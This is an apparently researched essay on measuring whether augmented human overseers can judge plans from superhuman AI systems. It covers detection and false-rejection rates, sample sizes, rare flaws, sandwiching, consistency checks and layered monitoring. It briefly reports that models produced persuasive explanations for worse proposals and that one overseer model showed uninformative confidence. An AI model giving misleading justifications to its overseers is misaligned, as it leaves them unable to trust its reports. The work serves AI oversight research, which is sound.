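An economist who rejected every plan would have a detection rate of 100 per cent and be useless, so testers must also count the sound plans she rejects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people spot faint signals, combines the two rates into a measure of how well someone tells flawed plans from sound ones:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

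Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Suppose the economist catches 40 per cent of flawed plans without the aid and rejects 10 per cent of sound ones. Her d′ is −0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.03. If she catches 60 per cent with the aid but also rejects 22 per cent of sound plans, her d′ is still 1.03. The aid has only made her stricter, and her government could have got the same result by asking her to reject more plans.

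Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift of this kind in five AI overseers. The overseers checked restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's conditions. The researchers attached increasingly detailed accounts of the checking that had supposedly gone into each recommendation. The overseers caught at least 99 per cent of the errors throughout, but their false rejections rose from 39 to 60 per cent. In a batch of 500 flawed and 500 correct recommendations, they would miss 7 fewer errors and reject 105 more correct recommendations. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false rejection. Approving a ruinous tax reform might well do that much more harm than delaying a good one, but the government should know that it is making this trade-off.

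Some studies of people already report both kinds of error. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared how people checked court claims over unpaid debts with and without an AI assistant. The assistant raised precision (the share of people's positive findings that were correct), and there was no evidence that it lowered recall (the share of true cases that people found).

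Counting false rejections is hard because a plan that testers believe is sound may have a flaw they missed. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of AI judges, people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found that 22 pointed to real errors other than the planted ones. Two more came from mistakes in the answer key, and one was unclear. Testers should therefore have the economist name the flaw each time she rejects a plan, and have other experts check for it. If the augmentation works very well, those experts may not understand her objection and may wrongly count it as a false rejection.

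The third score is calibration, which testers would measure by asking the economist how sure she is of each verdict. If she gave 100 verdicts at 90 per cent confidence and were perfectly calibrated, chance could still put the number of correct ones anywhere from about 84 to 96, so a test of that size would reveal only severe overconfidence. The test would still be worth doing, because one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so its confidence gave no useful warning of its mistakes.

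### How many plans it would take

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the detection rates without and with the aid, and *p̄* is their average, the number of flawed plans needed in each condition is about

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

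For a rise from 40 to 60 per cent, the top of the fraction is about 3.87 and the bottom is 0.04, which gives 97. The other rows use the rough gains assumed earlier for particular augmentations.

| Possible cause of the gain | Detection without it | Detection with it | Flawed plans in each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 40% | 60% | 97 |
| A stimulant | 50% | 58% | about 610 |
| Seven more IQ points | 10% | 21% | about 170 |
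| Adult gene editing, on an optimistic guess | 10% | 76% | about 8 |

Large gains would be obvious after a few plans, but detecting the gains available now would take hundreds. Even the first row, with as many sound plans as flawed ones, would require the economist to judge 388 packages. At one per working day, that would take her about 20 months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double five times before she finished.

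Several overseers could share the work, but verdicts by the same person would not be independent, because some people judge better than others. If each overseer judges 20 flawed plans in one condition and the correlation between verdicts by the same person is 0.1, the number of plans needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The 97 plans become about 281, spread over 14 overseers per condition.

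Testers need still more plans to show that an overseer almost never fails. Suppose the economist catches all of 300 planted flaws. An overseer who misses 1 per cent of flaws would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same, so testers can conclude only that the economist's miss rate is probably below 1 per cent. In general the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of flaws, so she would have to catch 3,000 in a row to show a miss rate below one in a thousand.

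### Rare flaws

In an efficient test, half the plans are flawed. Real plans may be flawed much less often, and people miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

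Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 such comparisons in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not change significantly. Professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. The size of the shift may be exaggerated, since smaller studies reported larger effects. Searching an image is also much simpler than judging a reform.

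If only 1 per cent of plans were flawed, a realistic test would need 9,700 plans to include 97 flawed ones. Testers could instead use a balanced test to measure how well the economist tells flawed plans from sound ones, and a smaller test with rare flaws to measure how strict she is in practice. They could hide the second test in her ordinary work, because alertness may fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people working with an AI agent resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that an overseer who knows she is being tested will do better than she does in her ordinary work.

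### Where the answer key runs out

To test an overseer, somebody has to know which of the test plans are flawed. People can plant only flaws they understand, and historical results exist only for plans that people thought of and tried. The economist could therefore pass every available test and still misjudge the AI system's 400 measures.

Researchers can imitate part of the gap between human overseers and superhuman AI with a method called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues used for AI assistants. They choose an AI system that is better than ordinary people at a task but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers with its help, and experts grade the results only at the end. A test of an implant could have junior officials use it to judge reforms that only leading economists can judge unaided. If the officials did as well as the economists, the implant would have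 improved their judgment by a known amount.

Bowman and colleagues hope that methods which pass such tests will eventually work without experts, even where AI systems outperform the best of them. But an aid that lifts a junior official to the level of a leading economist may do nothing for the economist, for example if it works by supplying textbook knowledge she already has.

The answer key also becomes less reliable as flaws get harder. Ebadian and colleagues asked people with graduate training in machine learning to check some of the planted flaws, and estimated that 86 per cent of the whole set were valid. But among the flaws that all three of their strongest models missed, reviewers accepted only 52 of 79, or 66 per cent. They often saw the rejected flaws as legitimate alternatives. If an answer key is wrong or unclear for a third of the pairs, a perfect judge who can only guess on those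 will agree with it about 83 per cent of the time. Only one person reviewed each item, so some of the disputed flaws may be real. Ebadian and colleagues add that the only way to settle some design choices is to run both experiments.

Testers can at least measure how the economist's advantage changes with difficulty. If the aid helps as much with the hardest known flaws as with easy ones, testers can reasonably expect some benefit on slightly harder ones. That expectation weakens as plans get further beyond the hardest test item, and these measurements can't reveal a correlated failure that occurs only on plans by a particular AI system.

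### What an IQ test can measure

An intelligence test takes less time than judging 388 reforms, but it works badly at the extremes. An IQ score is a person's rank in the population converted into points, and testers estimate the ranks from a sample. A sample of 2,000 people would contain about three above 145 and probably nobody above 160, so testers would have no one in the sample to base a score of 205 on.

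Tests can also be too easy to measure high ability. *Robustness of statistical methods* describes this ceiling effect, in which scores bunch near the maximum and no longer reflect differences in ability. Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *Extended Norms*, published new tables for a widely used children's test because some gifted children were getting the top score on its subtests. *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement* also found that, in a group of ninth-grade pupils, perfect scores made the link between ability and achievement look weaker than it was.

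Adaptive tests, which give harder questions to people who answer correctly, raise the ceiling on the ability a test can measure. Schneider and Krüger (2026), in *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children*, gave 36 mathematically gifted adolescents both an adaptive test and a conventional one. Most of the overall scores did not differ significantly, but the conventional test tended to give higher IQs. They also cite an earlier comparison in which different tests agreed on average but gave significantly different results for 12 to 38 per cent of individuals. Differences like these could easily hide a five-point gain from augmentation.

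Tests of some abilities have no ceiling, because testers can make the task harder without being able to do it themselves. They can ask the economist to keep track of 10 interacting quantities, then 20, then 30, and have a computer mark her answers. That would show directly whether she could now follow the step in the argument that she couldn't follow before. But in ordinary people, good working memory tends to go with good reasoning, and this might not hold for someone whose implant improved only memory. A high score would then be weaker evidence of good judgement than the same score from someone without an implant.

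### Checks that go beyond known answers

One check is to take the aid away and ask the economist to defend her verdict. If an assistant led her to a clash between measures 12 and 340, she should still be able to explain it. This works much better for rejections than for approvals, since she can point to a flaw but not to the absence of one. She would also fail this test where the aid had helped most, because without it she can't follow an argument that requires keeping thirty quantities in mind. A fluent defense is also weak evidence of good judgment, since Ebadian and colleagues found that models could produce persuasive explanations even when they had chosen the worse proposal.

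Overseers augmented by unrelated methods could check each other. Suppose one uses an implant, another uses an AI assistant, and each misses 30 per cent of planted flaws. If their errors are independent, both should miss the same flaw about 9 per cent of the time. If they both miss the same flaw 20 per cent of the time, their errors overlap and the second overseer adds less than her own score suggests. Even overseers whose errors are independent on planted flaws may share a blind spot on superhuman plans, since both have human brains and probably a similar education. More overseers would also reject more sound plans. If any one of three independent overseers can reject a plan, and each rejects 10 per cent of sound plans, together they would reject 27 per cent. Still, a second reviewer may be a better use of money than more planted tests. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding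 test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

A government could also enhance people in small steps, so that each group is only slightly ahead of the group that checks it. Gaining 50 IQ points five at a time would take ten rounds. If each group had a 95 per cent chance of judging the next correctly, all ten judgements would be right only 60 per cent of the time. Small steps are also hard to measure. If five points raised an overseer's detection rate from 10 to 17 per cent, testers would need about 370 flawed plans in each condition to detect the improvement. If each round relied on choosing genomes, ten rounds would take more than two centuries.

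Forecasts can be checked against later events, even when no expert knew the answers in advance. Before a reform starts, the economist could forecast wages, prices and unemployment for each of the next 12 months, and anyone could compare her forecasts with the official figures. It would take about 110 independent forecasts to distinguish an overseer who is right 90 per cent of the time from one who is right 80 per cent of the time. Forecasts about one economy are far from independent, so she would need more. She might also be excellent at predicting next year's prices but poor at predicting whether a reform will ruin the country in the reform's fifteenth year. The test also can't show what would have happened under the plans she rejected.

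*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes a way to catch some errors without waiting for outcomes. People may not know the value of a chess position, but they know that its mirror image with the colours swapped must have the same value. Similarly, testers could give the economist the same reform twice, months apart, with the measures reordered and renamed. If she approved one version and rejected the other, at least one verdict would be wrong. Such a test can be hard to pass. In Ebadian and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound proposal 66 per cent of the time, but chose it in both orders of presentation for only 43 per cent of the pairs. However, an overseer who approved everything would be perfectly consistent, so passing the check doesn't show that someone judges well.

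### Taking her word for it

The ministers who receive the economist's verdict can work out how far to trust her approval, even though they can't follow the plan or her reasoning. Suppose that one plan in ten is flawed, and that in tests she caught 90 per cent of flawed plans and rejected 10 per cent of sound ones. Of 1,000 plans, she would approve 10 flawed and 810 sound ones, so an approved plan would have a 1.2 per cent chance of being flawed. If she caught only 40 per cent of flawed superhuman plans, the chance would be about 7 per cent, not much better than the 10 per cent without review. Ministers who would tolerate a 2 per cent chance need her to catch about 84 per cent of flawed plans, so she can do only slightly worse on superhuman plans than in the tests.

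They can trust these figures more if someone other than the aid's maker ran the tests, kept the planted flaws secret and published the failures. They can also keep some of the oversight for themselves. Gaube and colleagues describe several layers of oversight, in which some people judge individual outputs and others monitor the whole system over days or weeks. Monitoring the system doesn't require understanding a plan. An ordinary official can notice that the economist has stopped rejecting anything, or that her forecasts have begun to prove wrong, and suspend her authority until somebody finds out why.

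Ministers need less evidence to trust the economist when she rejects a plan than when she approves one, since a rejection usually leaves the country as it was. They could begin by relying on her approval only for plans that could do little damage, and extend her authority as her record grows. Unaugmented people can often tell whether a decision can be undone, even if they can't judge its merits. Ministers could therefore rely on her approval of a package that the country could reverse within a year, but not of one that it couldn't, whatever her test scores.
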